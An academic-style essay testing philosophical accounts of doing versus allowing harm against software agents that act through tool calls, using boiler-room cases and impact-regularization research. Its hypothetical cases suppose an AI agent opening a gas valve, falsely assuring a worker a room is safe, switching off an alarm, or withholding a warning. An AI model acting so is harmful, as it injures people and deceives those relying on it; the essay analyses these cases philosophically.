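# Doing and allowing harm: testing the philosophical accounts on software agents

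## The distinction between doing and allowing harm, and the cases to be judged

The distinction between doing and allowing harm separates two ways a person can be connected with a harm they could have affected. Someone who pushes a boulder onto another person does harm, while someone who fails to stop a boulder that is already rolling merely allows harm. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the moral claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, other things equal. Much of practical ethics depends on this claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, anyone who rejects it loses the usual objections to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and to bombing civilians where that would lower the total number of deaths in a war.

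Fiona Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) illustrates the distinction with two cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once.

In Push, a boulder blocks Bob's only road to the hospital. He pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, who cannot get free. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He does not drive into its path, and the boulder kills Victor.

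Victor suffers the same death in each case, and Bob could spare him only by losing his own life. Yet most people think that Bob may refuse to use his car but must not push the boulder. A few readers will think that a man may do anything to save himself. For them, Woollard's article on driverless cars, *The New Trolley Problem*, suggests making Bob's loss smaller. They should eventually find a loss that would excuse him for not rescuing Victor but not for killing him.

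Giving up the doctrine would mean revising much of ordinary morality. According to Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, people would then either be allowed to kill to protect their personal projects, since they may already let strangers die for the sake of those projects, or be required to make constant sacrifices to save strangers, since they may not kill them. Woollard also acknowledges that the doctrine is puzzling on its face, because Victor dies in both cases and would have lived in either if Bob had behaved differently.

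James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight of its own. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones, who has the same motive, goes in to drown his cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels made the cases alike in every other respect, so that if we judged Smith's conduct to be worse, it could only be because Smith killed and Jones let die. He thought we judge them equally bad, and that Jones could not defend himself by saying he "only" let the boy die. In his view, people think killing is worse because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die they hear about involve humane doctors.

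According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn replies that Rachels tested the wrong claim. The doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify a harm, not how much blame an unjustified harm deserves. Quinn compares this to a police search. Your right to keep the police out of your home gives way more easily than your right to keep out ordinary citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even though a snakebite excuses Bob in Non-Interpose and not in Push. (Frances Kamm doubts that they are equally wicked. If killing one of the two men would bring the child back, she thinks it might be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.) Quinn's reply blocks the step from the bathtub case to a general conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to believe the doctrine. It also implies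 that finding that an agent merely allowed a harm does not clear the agent.

### Distinctions that resemble this one

Several other questions about a harm tend to get mixed up with this one, and each can push a verdict the wrong way.

Whether an agent does or allows harm is a separate question from whether the agent intended it. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has still killed the pedestrian, and a person may let a child drown in order to inherit. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which began the modern debate, gave the example of a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. If he steers towards the one, he kills that man without aiming at his death. Foot also offered a practical sign of what someone aims at, which is what they would do if the victim survived.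 If the man on the track survived, the driver would not then try to kill him. But a judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a riot needs the death, so if the hanging failed he would have to arrange another.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also separate from how easy the harm is to avoid. Refraining from killing is usually easier than saving a life, but throwing someone a life preserver takes only a second, and refraining from killing can be hard physical work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has to cling to a tree to keep a light vehicle with failed brakes from rolling into a pedestrian.

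The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also different from the distinction between making harm certain and leaving it possible. People sometimes use the second when they say that God only allowed a murder, meaning that he left it possible without making it certain. That distinction is real and may matter morally, but it doesn't separate doing from allowing. A poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim who dies of them. The only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by leaving it dry, but still only allows it to die.

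The last question is whether the conduct was wrong, which is separate from whether it did or allowed harm. Killing in self-defence can be permissible, and letting one's own children starve is appalling. If "doing harm" meant harming in the worse way, the doctrine would be true by definition and uninformative. Everyday verbs do carry some moral judgement, however. Jonathan Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, observed that whether someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was that person's job. People can easily describe machines in the same way. If a company installs a program to watch for gas leaks and the program fails to report one, saying that it killed whoever breathed the gas may be a fair complaint about a duty, but it leaves open how the program was connected with the death.

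Of the distinctions that resemble the one between doing and allowing harm, the closest is between action and inaction, and the two are easy to confuse because "doing something" can also mean acting. Foot noticed that they don't match. An actor who stays at home on the night of a performance generally spoils it, rather than allowing it to be spoiled, even though he took no action. An action can also merely allow harm. Woollard, interviewed by Richard Marshall, counts cancelling a direct debit to a charity as merely allowing the harm that follows, because the person only keeps their own money from helping. Woollard also borrows an example from Jeff McMahan, in which a man snatches a stranger's wallet to pay for an operation he needs to avoid disfigurement. The stranger runs after him and takes the wallet back, which is an action but merely allows the disfigurement.

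Not everyone accepts these classifications. The cancelled direct debit is based on a story in Bennett's lectures, in which an accountant with power of attorney is about to sign away a tenth of his client's income to pay for a village well, and the client telephones to stop him. Bennett classes the telephone call with pushing, because the village loses its well as a result of something the client did. He concedes that nobody sees any moral difference between making that call and never sending the money, and he treats this as evidence that the line has no moral importance. A defender of the doctrine can take the same evidence to show that Bennett has drawn the line in the wrong place.

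The dispute matters more for software than for people, because software keeps a log of what it sent and when. An investigator can apparently tell from this log whether a program acted, but the log does not show whether the program did harm or allowed it. The cancelled direct debit, for example, would appear as one more instruction to a bank.

### Software agents and tool calls

A software agent is an AI model, here usually a language model, connected to a program that lets it act over many steps. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of such systems, distinguishes the technical use of "agent" from the philosophical one. In the technical use, an agent is a program that carries out tasks with some autonomy. Philosophers use "agency" to mean the exercise of a capacity to act, which they commonly explain through intentions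 and other mental states. A system can be an agent in the technical sense while it remains disputed whether it is one in the philosophical sense.

A language model produces only text, and the program around it turns that text into actions such as opening a valve. Before the model starts work, the program gives it the task and a list of functions. Each entry gives the function's name, a description of its effect, and the details a request must contain, such as which valve and which position. The operator, meaning the person or company that deploys the agent, decides which functions go on the list and what they can reach. To use a function, the model generates a request, known as a tool call, in the same way it generates any other text. The request follows a set format, for example `set_valve(boiler_gas, open)`. The program recognises the format, checks that the function exists and that the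 agent has permission to use it, and sends the command to the equipment. It then returns the result as more text, which becomes part of the input for the model's next output. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the task ends.

Two features of this arrangement matter for judging harm. First, the same process produces both commands and remarks. The tool call above and the sentence "The boiler room is safe" are both strings of text, distinguished by who receives them. A program executes the call without considering whether it is a good idea, whereas a person reads the sentence and decides what to do about it. Second, an agent may send no command or message at a given step, but many designs require some output at every step. These designs include a command such as "wait", which designers call a no-op because they stipulate that it does nothing, so even inaction leaves an entry in the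 log.

Each case to be judged is one output by one running agent: a tool call, a message, or silence at a step when it could have sent something. The company that trained the model and the operator who connected it to the building may also have done or allowed harm, but their conduct needs its own assessment. Woollard similarly separates the people who design, own and use a driverless car from the car itself, which is the "immediate agent" because it carries out the decision to swerve or stay on course.

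The tests that philosophers propose can be applied to a machine without first settling whether it is a moral agent. They turn on what would have happened otherwise, how many alternatives were open, what sequence of events led to the injury, and whose property stood in the way. Whether those questions have answers does not depend on whether the machine has a mind. Bennett took the same approach to human beings, drawing his line in terms with no moral content and treating excuses such as unavoidable ignorance separately. Woollard is more cautious, and warns that the classification itself may come out differently without a human being in the role. In the shorter *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard holds that there must be some constraint against such cars doing harm, though its precise form is still unsettled. Woollard's caution is a reason to watch for where the tests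 fail to give a clear answer when the agent is a program, but hardly a reason not to apply them.

### The four cases

The philosophers wrote about boulders, trams and, more recently, cars. Applying their tests to an agent that acts through tool calls extrapolates from their work and requires new cases.

Suppose that a software agent manages an office building through 40 functions, which read sensors, set valves, lock doors, switch alarms on and off, or send messages to staff. In each case below, gas in the boiler room poisons a maintenance worker. The agent foresees this, in the sense that the working text it generates before its output contains the prediction, but it does not aim to poison him. It is pursuing some ordinary end, such as keeping the heating on schedule, and if the worker went home early, it would have no reason to find another way of hurting him. By Foot's crowbar test, his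 injury is not part of the agent's plan.

Valve: The agent opens a gas valve. Gas flows into the boiler room, where the worker is, and poisons him.

In the case called Message, the room already contains gas. The worker writes to the agent to ask whether it is safe to go in, and the agent replies that it is. He goes in, and the gas poisons him. In one version he would not have entered without an answer, and in the other he would have entered unless someone warned him.

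In the Alarm case, a gas leak has begun by itself, and an alarm would have warned the worker in time. The agent switches the alarm off, and the gas poisons the worker.

In Silence, a gas leak has started by itself, and nothing else will warn the worker. The agent detects the leak in its sensor readings but sends no warning. The gas poisons him.

Valve resembles Push, and Silence resembles Non-Interpose. Valve and Silence are the easier pair, so if an account has trouble with them, its defenders will need to explain why. One large difference from Bob's situation is that the agent has no snakebite and could give a warning by writing a line of text. Its conduct in Silence is therefore very hard to justify, perhaps as hard as in Valve, and a reader who feels strongly about this may want to call Silence a case of doing harm. That would again confuse the distinction between doing and allowing harm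 with wrongness, or with how easily the agent could have prevented the harm.

Message is difficult because the harm passes through the worker's own decision. Foot counts letting someone walk into a trap when you could warn him as allowing harm, but the agent in Message does more than fail to warn. She also says that neither "do" nor "allow" quite fits many of the things people bring about, such as a man's death when someone gets him to sea in a leaky boat. A false assurance about a boiler room seems rather like that case. Bennett would not mind that neither verb fits. When someone hires a killer, the victim dies because of what the hirer did, even if we hesitate to say that the hirer killed anyone. Woollard, however, notes that we do not typically speak of an agent as doing or allowing a harm when the sequence ran wholly through another person's independent will. The worker's will is less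 independent after a false answer to the one question he asked than it would be if he knew about the gas. The effect of the false answer also depends on the version of the case. If he is waiting for an answer, silence would have kept him out of the room. If he enters unless warned, silence would have left him to the gas, and the false answer sends him where he was already going.

In Alarm, the agent acts but did not create the danger. The alarm is a barrier, meaning anything that would have stopped a harmful process from reaching its victim. It is also a safeguard, a barrier that someone put there for that purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether people who remove barriers do harm or allow it. The case leaves out who installed the alarm and whether it needs the agent's help to keep working, because on some accounts the verdict depends on such facts. Variants of the case can supply them.

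In all four cases, the agent foresees the injury but does not aim at it, the poisoning is certain, and a different choice at the relevant step would have kept the worker safe without any significant sacrifice. Rachels matched Smith with Jones for the same purpose, though these cases cannot be matched as closely as his. If an account classifies some of them as doing harm and others as allowing it, the reason should be a difference in how the agent's output is connected with the gas and the worker.

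### Two standards for an account

The first test of an account is whether it gives a determinate verdict, meaning a classification that follows from the facts of the case without an optional choice about how to describe it. Bennett similarly wanted two classes that do not overlap and that together cover every case in which a person's conduct makes them in some way responsible for what happened, and he did not want the line between them to be "at the mercy of controversy". Ordinary talk of killing and letting die meets neither requirement. People describe unplugging a dying patient's respirator as letting the patient die, and neglecting a houseplant as killing it.

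The wording of a case is especially likely to mislead us. Bennett invented the verb "pormit", which means not putting a certain thing in the path of another, to show how little the word "not" proves. If we say that a man pormitted a rolling vehicle with a rock, his failure to stop it sounds like a deed. Programmers routinely coin such verbs when they name functions. One building system might offer a function called `silence_alarm`, while another has the agent stop the alarm by declining to renew it. An account that classified Alarm by the grammar of the function's name would only be tracking how programmers name things. The two designs may differ in ways that do matter, such as whether the alarm runs without the agent's help, but then the classification should rest on those differences.

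Determinacy alone is easy to achieve. The rule that every tool call and every message is a doing and every silence an allowing settles all four cases immediately. But it also implies that the absent actor merely allowed the performance to be spoiled, and that the donor who cancels a direct debit does harm to the people the charity would have fed. So an account's verdicts must also be credible, which we can check by applying it to cases where the answer is hardly in doubt. If it implies that Bob merely allowed Victor's death in Push, something is wrong with it. Much of the literature consists of searching for such counterexamples, which Shelly Kagan called "gimmicky" cases. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* distinguishes counterexamples to one formulation of a test, which a better formulation may avoid, from the more serious ones that threaten every test built on the same idea.

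Credibility comes in degrees, and a single odd verdict need not refute an account. Bennett accepts that his distinction will sometimes depart from everyday speech, and tries to explain why speech misleads us in those cases. Woollard treats Push and Non-Interpose as uncontroversial. She admits that readers may at first reject her classification of some harder cases, but argues that a distinction drawn there has the moral importance people attach to doing and allowing. Either defence can succeed, but it is harder to defend an odd verdict about a case as plain as Push than about one like Message, where few people begin with a firm opinion.

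Applying an account may also require facts that the case as stated does not supply, such as who paid for the alarm. This does not make the account indeterminate, since someone can look those facts up. The account is indeterminate if, once all the facts are known, its answer still depends on whether one chooses to describe the agent as switching off an alarm or as no longer keeping it on.

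## Comparing with what would have happened without the agent

One way to tell doing harm from allowing it is to compare what happened with a baseline, the situation as it would have been without the agent. If the harm would not have occurred in the baseline, the agent did the harm. If it would have occurred anyway, and the agent could have prevented it, the agent merely allowed it. This test works well for two drownings described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who pushes a man's head under water does harm, because the man would have lived if that person had never existed. A bystander who fails to save a man who cannot swim allows harm, because the man would have drowned without the bystander too.

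The test needs to specify which harm it is about. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Shelly Kagan's version compares how well off the victim is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not existed. Kagan describes a king who stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She would have been worse off without him, so by this version he did her no harm. Woollard avoids this result by comparing particular harms, since without the king there would have been no stab wound. In the boiler room, the harm is the worker's poisoning, so the test ignores whether the agent saved him from a fire last month.

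### Removing less and less of the agent

Even when we identify the harm correctly, Kagan's test gives the wrong answer if the agent's existence prevented something better from happening. In one of Kagan's cases, a king dies and his elder son takes the throne. The younger son wastes his inheritance and has to ask his brother for food. The new king refuses, and the younger son starves to death. If the elder son had never been born, the younger would have become king and eaten well. Kagan's test therefore implies that the new king did the harm, though he plainly only allowed it.

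Software agents often do jobs that someone else would otherwise have done. Suppose that, without the agent, the operator of the office building would have hired a night engineer, who would have noticed the leak and phoned the worker. Kagan's test then implies that the agent did the harm in Silence, where it detects a leak and sends no warning. If the operator would have hired nobody, the test implies that the agent merely allowed the harm. The verdict depends on whether the operator would have hired an engineer, although the leak, the sensor readings and the agent's silence are the same either way.

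Supposing that the agent existed but was somewhere else at the time doesn't fix the comparison either, as Bennett shows in *Negation and Abstention*. In his example, a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff, and a man who could stop it with a rock does nothing. But someone set the vehicle rolling only because he saw the man standing there. If the man had been absent, the vehicle would have been safe, so the comparison counts a plain case of allowing as doing. A contractor might similarly leave a gas pipe uncapped because the control panel shows that the agent is online and watching for leaks.

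Bennett thinks we can rescue the idea by leaving the person where they are and removing only the exercise of their agency. He finds this version in Alan Donagan's *The Theory of Morality* (1977), which contrasts intervening in the course of nature with abstaining from intervening. Suppose a woman's head moves. If a brick hit it, her agency was not involved. If she nodded, she intervened. If she felt a sneeze coming that she could have suppressed and decided to let it happen, she exercised her agency, but events took the course they would have taken without it.

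Bennett calls the resulting distinction active/passive. A person merely allows an outcome if they could have behaved so that it did not happen, and it would have happened even if they had exercised no agency, as though asleep or on autopilot. This gives the right result for the king, because a king in a trance would not have fed his brother either. The person need not be idle. The man who leaves the rock where it is may be busy making a daisy chain, and so intervening in the course of nature in many ways, but the vehicle would still have gone over the cliff if he had been in a stupor.

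Bennett changes Donagan's test in a way that matters for Message. Donagan counts an event as part of the course of nature only if no human agency affects it between the conduct and the outcome. If you start a fire that I could have stopped you from starting, then on Donagan's view I did not even allow it to start. Bennett thinks this treats two questions as one: whether I intervened and whether somebody else did. He removes only the agency of the person whose conduct is in question and leaves everyone else's in place. Without this change, Donagan's test could not classify any failure to warn a worker who then walks into the gas by his own choice.

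The active/passive distinction has trouble with involuntary movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Bennett's in which an alarm will sound if Henry presses a button. A muscular spasm that he can barely control is about to jerk his hand onto the button, but he suppresses it and the alarm stays silent. The alarm would have sounded without the exercise of his agency, so by Donagan's test Henry actively keeps it silent, although he seems merely to refrain from setting it off.

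The reverse case is just as awkward for Donagan's test. A man feels a spasm coming on that will make his body push a parked vehicle down a slope. He could suppress it but chooses not to. By Donagan's test he merely allows the vehicle to roll, and Bennett suspects that few people will be comfortable with that description. He explains that we speak confidently of allowing only when we think both that the outcome would have come about without our agency and that most other things we could have done would also have led to it. He regards Donagan's test as half of the ordinary distinction and his own count of the agent's options as the other half.

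Donagan's test also gives odd verdicts in cases without spasms. This matters because spasms are rare, and a defender of Donagan might accept a few odd verdicts about them. Frances Howard-Snyder, in the 2002 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man who wakes to find a large rock rolling towards him. If he moves, it will kill a group of children down the hill. He tenses his muscles, fights the urge to run, and lets it hit him. Since the rock would also have hit him if he had stayed asleep, Donagan's test implies that he merely allowed his body to stop it.

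### The test applied to the four cases

An investigator who extends Donagan's test to a software agent has to decide what removing its agency means. The most natural interpretation is that the model generates nothing at the step in question, while the building and the program around the model carry on as usual.

Without the agent, the gas valve in Valve would have stayed shut, so the agent does harm. In Alarm, the alarm would have sounded and the worker would have got out, so the agent does harm there too. The verdict is the same whoever installed the alarm, although people disagree about cases where an agent withdraws protection it provided itself.

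In Silence, the gas would have poisoned the worker anyway, and the agent could have warned him, so it merely allowed the harm. That verdict is credible, but it doesn't mean the agent had nothing to do with the poisoning. Bennett calls it a muddle to infer this from the fact that the worker would have been poisoned with the agent switched off. A death implies nothing about how I behaved if my agency really plays no part in it, but if I could have prevented it and chose not to, it is a consequence of how I used my agency, even if it would also have happened while I slept. Bennett finds no reason to think that the case against what I did is weaker because the death would have happened anyway, and he observes that Donagan didn't use the distinction when defending absolute moral prohibitions later in the same book.

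This comparison gives different results for the two versions of Message. If the worker was waiting for an answer, he would have stayed outside without one, so the agent does harm by telling him that the room is safe. If he was going to go in unless someone warned him, he would have gone in without an answer too. The agent could have prevented this by telling the truth, so it merely allowed the harm. The agent sends the same false sentence in both versions and may be unable to tell which kind of worker it is talking to.

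It is not absurd for a verdict to depend on the victim's habits, since whether I harm you by putting nuts in the soup depends on whether you are allergic. But it seems wrong to put a false assurance in the same class as saying nothing. Suppose that the worker who would have gone in anyway reads the reply, believes it, and leaves his breathing mask on its hook. Donagan's test can handle this case, because the reply made a difference to whether he wore the mask. Now suppose that he owns no mask, but has the reply in mind as he opens the door. The test gives the same verdict as it would if he had never looked at his telephone, even though the lie helped to bring him into the room and would have had no effect on anyone if he had not read it.

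The test is still determinate here, in the sense that the answer follows from the facts. The relevant fact is what the worker would have done without a reply, which no log records and which he may not know himself. An investigator could look at how he behaved on other days when his messages went unanswered. If he sometimes waited and sometimes went in, the most the investigator can establish may be a probability, and the test as Bennett states it has no place for one. (He says that he is pretending determinism for the sake of simplicity.)

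### Back-up causes

A back-up cause is something that would have produced the same harm if the agent had not. Howard-Snyder's example is an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, or had never existed, his colleague Hans would have done the torturing in the same way and at the same time. By the tests of existence and presence, Franz merely allowed the death. Howard-Snyder notes that the case can be revised to work against Donagan's test too. One way is to have Hans stand by, ready to take over if Franz goes blank. She adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Hans's readiness in no way reduces Franz's wrongdoing. Unlike the odd verdicts about spasms, this one is not tolerable, because what Franz does is so clearly a case of killing.

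*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the failure to what Woollard calls the difference assumption. All these tests assume that when someone does or allows harm, their behaviour makes the difference to whether it occurs. They differ only over what in the agent makes the difference. Woollard argues against the assumption using Howard-Snyder's assassin Sassan, whose colleague will shoot the victim if Sassan hesitates. If Sassan cannot stop his colleague, the victim will die whatever Sassan does, but if Sassan fires the fatal shot, he has still done the harm. Philosophers of causation have long accepted that one event can cause another even when something else would otherwise have caused it, and Woollard sees no reason why doing harm should be different.

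Software operators often set up back-ups of this kind, so that the surrounding program passes a request to a second model if the first refuses it or takes too long to answer. Suppose that in Valve the heating schedule calls for gas, and that a second model would also have opened the valve. If the agent had generated nothing, the program would have timed out and forwarded the request, the second model would have opened the valve, and the gas would still have poisoned the worker. The agent could have prevented this by messaging him. By Donagan's test, the agent therefore merely allowed the poisoning, even though it opened the valve that let the gas through. If it had no way to warn him or stop the second model, it did not even allow the poisoning, because the agent could not have prevented it.

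In this way, an operator could turn most cases of its agent doing harm into cases of allowing harm by adding a line to a settings file. If the operator runs two models that back each other up, whichever one opens the valve, the other would have opened it anyway, so it seems nobody did the harm.

A back-up can also change the verdict from allowing to doing. Suppose that in Silence the agent responds to the leak with the command "wait", and that the second model is more cautious. If the agent had failed to respond, the program would have sent the sensor readings to the second model, which would have warned the worker. By Donagan's test the agent now does the harm, for the same kind of reason that the king counted as doing harm by Kagan's test. So in a building with a reckless back-up for heating requests and a careful one for leaks, opening the valve counts as allowing harm and staying silent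 counts as doing it.

An investigator who names the harm more narrowly, as being poisoned by gas that this particular agent released, has already judged that the agent released the gas on the worker, which is what the test was supposed to establish. That harm would not have occurred without the agent, but the comparison can't settle a question that the investigator answered in describing the harm.

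Back-up causes also explain what went wrong with Message. The habit that would have taken the worker into the room anyway corresponds to Hans. If the lie is what actually moved him, the habit was only a back-up and should not count in the agent's favour. If he had stopped caring about the answer before it arrived, he went in out of habit and the lie played no part. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out what actually led him to enter, which can't be learned by comparing him with an imagined worker who received no reply.

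Woollard suggests a narrower use for the counterfactual tests, applying them to facts about the agent's behaviour rather than to the harm. If Sassan did not exist, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling the trigger was an action. Suppose he had instead let his colleague do the killing. The relevant fact would then be that he did not shoot his colleague, which would be true even if he did not exist, so it is an inaction. Similarly, "it sent the command to open the valve" would not be true of a software agent that did not exist, but "it sent no warning" would be. These results are the same however many back-ups there are. But the tests only separate actions from inactions, which an investigator can mostly do from the agent's log, and they leave open which fact about the agent explains the harm.

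### Can a no-op serve as the baseline?

With software, unlike with human beings, the investigator can replace what the agent sent with a no-op, such as "wait". This solves the problem of the second model, because "wait" is a valid answer and the program therefore does not forward the request. In Valve, the valve would have stayed shut, so the agent again counts as doing harm. In Silence, the agent did send "wait", so the baseline is what happened, and the agent counts as merely allowing the harm. The no-op does not help if a back-up monitors the building instead of the model, such as a routine that opens the valve whenever the heating falls behind schedule. Someone still has to decide which output counts as doing nothing, and from what moment to imagine the agent sending it.

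Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) worked on a closely related choice in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, before language-model agents were common. They wanted to stop agents from doing collateral damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They needed a baseline to decide which changes in the world to attribute to the agent, though they were not trying to classify harms. Their agents were small programs that learned by collecting rewards in simple grid worlds. At each step the agent scored r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the resulting state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. They defined the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, which is very nearly Donagan's abstention.

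An agent's effects can be measured against three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had sent only no-ops (commands that do nothing) from the beginning. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, then sent a no-op.

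In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues tried three measures of departure with the starting-state baseline, and two of them led the agent to take the dish away, which they call interference. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and under this baseline it counted as the agent's effect, so the agent prevented it. By the same reasoning, a building agent would be responsible for every leak that began after it was installed. Neither of the inaction baselines produced interference.

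In the vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. This is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start, so breaking it brought the world closer to the baseline. In terms of doing and allowing, an agent that puts the safe vase back on the belt counts as merely allowing it to break, because the comparison is with a world in which the agent never rescued it.

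Under the stepwise baseline, the vase is already safe when the agent reaches for it, so putting it back on the belt counts as breaking it. None of the versions with this baseline produced offsetting. The baseline needed one correction, because the vase is still intact when it lands on the belt, and comparing the two worlds at that moment shows no damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both worlds run on with the agent doing nothing and compared what followed. An investigator of Valve has to do the same, because nobody has been poisoned yet when the valve opens.

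This was a good result for the stepwise baseline, but it came from grid worlds with a perfect model of what a no-op would lead to. Krakovna and colleagues described a case where the baseline fails. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, a no-op at any point leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggested "following the road" as a better baseline, but conceded that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

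Later work did not find a replacement that suits every task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that doing nothing is often unsafe when a task needs continuous control, and that choosing a safe baseline for such tasks was an open problem. It also argued that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase indoors, but the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to do so. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the same family of baselines and found shortcomings in all of them.

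Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish deploying no agent from deploying an agent that does nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they count an agent's performance as detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened with no agent deployed. They model that situation separately from the agent's actions, and in their Minecraft example, doing nothing is one of the moves a deployed player can make. This is Kagan's comparison, and the case of the king is not an objection to using it for their purpose. Someone deciding whether to install a building agent should want to know whether the night engineer would have done better. But the answer evaluates the deployment as a whole and does not classify any single output as doing or allowing harm.

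It is not obvious what the no-op would be for a language model. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string, but depending on how the operator has set up the surrounding program, an empty string may end the task, trigger another attempt, or send the request to a second model. Refusal is another candidate. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes refusal as a "null action" that never breaks the document's absolute prohibitions, but it also states that refusing can conflict with the model's other values.

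### A valve held shut by a signal

The difficulty is clearest when safety depends on the agent continuing to do something. Suppose a spring pushes the boiler-room gas valve open, and an electric lock holds the valve shut for 60 seconds each time the lock receives a signal. The worker is in the room when the last signal arrives at noon. At 12:01, the valve opens and the gas poisons him.

The operator could have built this in two ways. In one design, the model has to send every signal, and at one minute past noon it sends "wait" instead. In the other, a loop in the surrounding program sends the signals, and just after noon the model sends a command that stops the loop. The table shows what would have happened to the valve, and the resulting verdict, under three ways of imagining the agent doing nothing.

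| What the investigator imagines | The model sends each signal, then sends "wait" | The program sends the signals, and the model stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces no output at that step | Valve opens: allowing | Valve stays shut: doing |
| The model and the surrounding program are both off | Valve opens: allowing | Valve opens: allowing |
| The agent carries on as it had been | Valve stays shut: doing | Valve stays shut: doing |

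The first row seems the most sensible. It also fits many people's view that letting go of a door you were holding shut differs from kicking away a wedge that was holding it shut. The two designs differ in whether the lock needs the model's help, and an account may reasonably give that difference some weight.

But the test gives no reason to choose the first row. A software agent is a model connected to a program, so switching off the agent could well mean switching off both, and then even an explicit command to stop the signals counts as merely allowing harm. The winding road example supports the last row. If "following the road" is the right baseline for a driver, then "keep sending the signal" looks like the right one for an agent whose job is to hold a valve shut. On that baseline, an agent that simply stops sending the signal has done harm.

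Donagan could rely on biology to separate a woman's agency from the rest of her. When she falls asleep, her heart keeps beating and her muscles may twitch, and these movements belong to the course of nature however anyone classifies them. In the building, an operator can move the signal loop from the model to the program in an afternoon. An investigator who knew every fact about the valve, the lock, the model and the loop would still have to choose what to imagine switched off before applying the test.

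## Counting the agent's options: Bennett's positive and negative facts

On Bennett's own account of the distinction, an investigator looks at everything the agent could have done at the time. Roughly, the agent did the harm if most of those options would have avoided it, and merely allowed the harm if most would have led to it. Because this account doesn't use a baseline in which the agent does nothing, the investigator might not have to decide which parts of a software agent to imagine switched off. A software agent's options also look easier to count than a person's, because the operator has listed the functions it may call.

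### The least informative fact

Bennett asks what fact about the agent's conduct, when added to the facts about the agent's surroundings, guarantees the harm. Many facts would do, so he picks the weakest, the one that gives the least information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who jogs while another person drowns. The fact that he jogged is enough to guarantee the drowning, since he could not have jogged and pulled her out at once. But the fact that he did not pull her out is also enough, and it is less informative because it leaves open whether he jogged, sang or slept. The weakest sufficient fact is therefore negative, and he merely allows the drowning. If a man pushes a parked vehicle towards a cliff, however, no fact about what he did not do is enough to guarantee the crash, so we need the positive fact that he pushed hard enough to start it rolling.

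The word "not" is a poor guide to which facts are negative, so Bennett needs another test. He borrows an idea from Kant, who observed that calling the soul non-mortal rules out only the mortal things and leaves the soul among infinitely many others. The idea is that a negative fact rules out very little. Being banished from Liechtenstein, for example, rules out far fewer places to live than being banished to it. Bennett doubts that anyone can measure how much a fact rules out in general, so he considers only facts about how one agent behaved at one time. He calls such a fact negative if it is true of nearly all the ways the agent could have behaved.

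In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett asks which group of the agent's options, if either, is by far the larger, and accepts that the question has no answer if neither is. This standard is stricter than the encyclopedia's summary, which refers to "most" of the options.

### Measuring the ways a body can move

Bennett pictures all the ways a person could have moved at a given moment as a square. Each point is one completely detailed way of moving, and staying still is one of the points. A line separates the movements that would have led to the harm from those that would not. Both sides usually contain infinitely many points, so he proposes comparing their areas instead of counting points. Two descriptions of a movement take up equal areas if they are equally specific. For example, drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and drifting south-west at 7, with the same margins of error, are equally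 specific. We can compare these descriptions because space and time have objective measures, but we could not say that "shocking pink" and "royal blue" are equally specific.

To show that one area is much larger than another, Bennett matches movements with what he calls echoes. Suppose a man could stop a rolling vehicle by kicking a rock into its path. A few dozen descriptions would cover the ways of doing this. Each has an echo, a similar kick at a slightly different angle that misses the rock. Together the echoes take up as much area as the successful kicks, but they are a tiny part of all the movements that would leave the rock where it is, since most of those look nothing like kicking.

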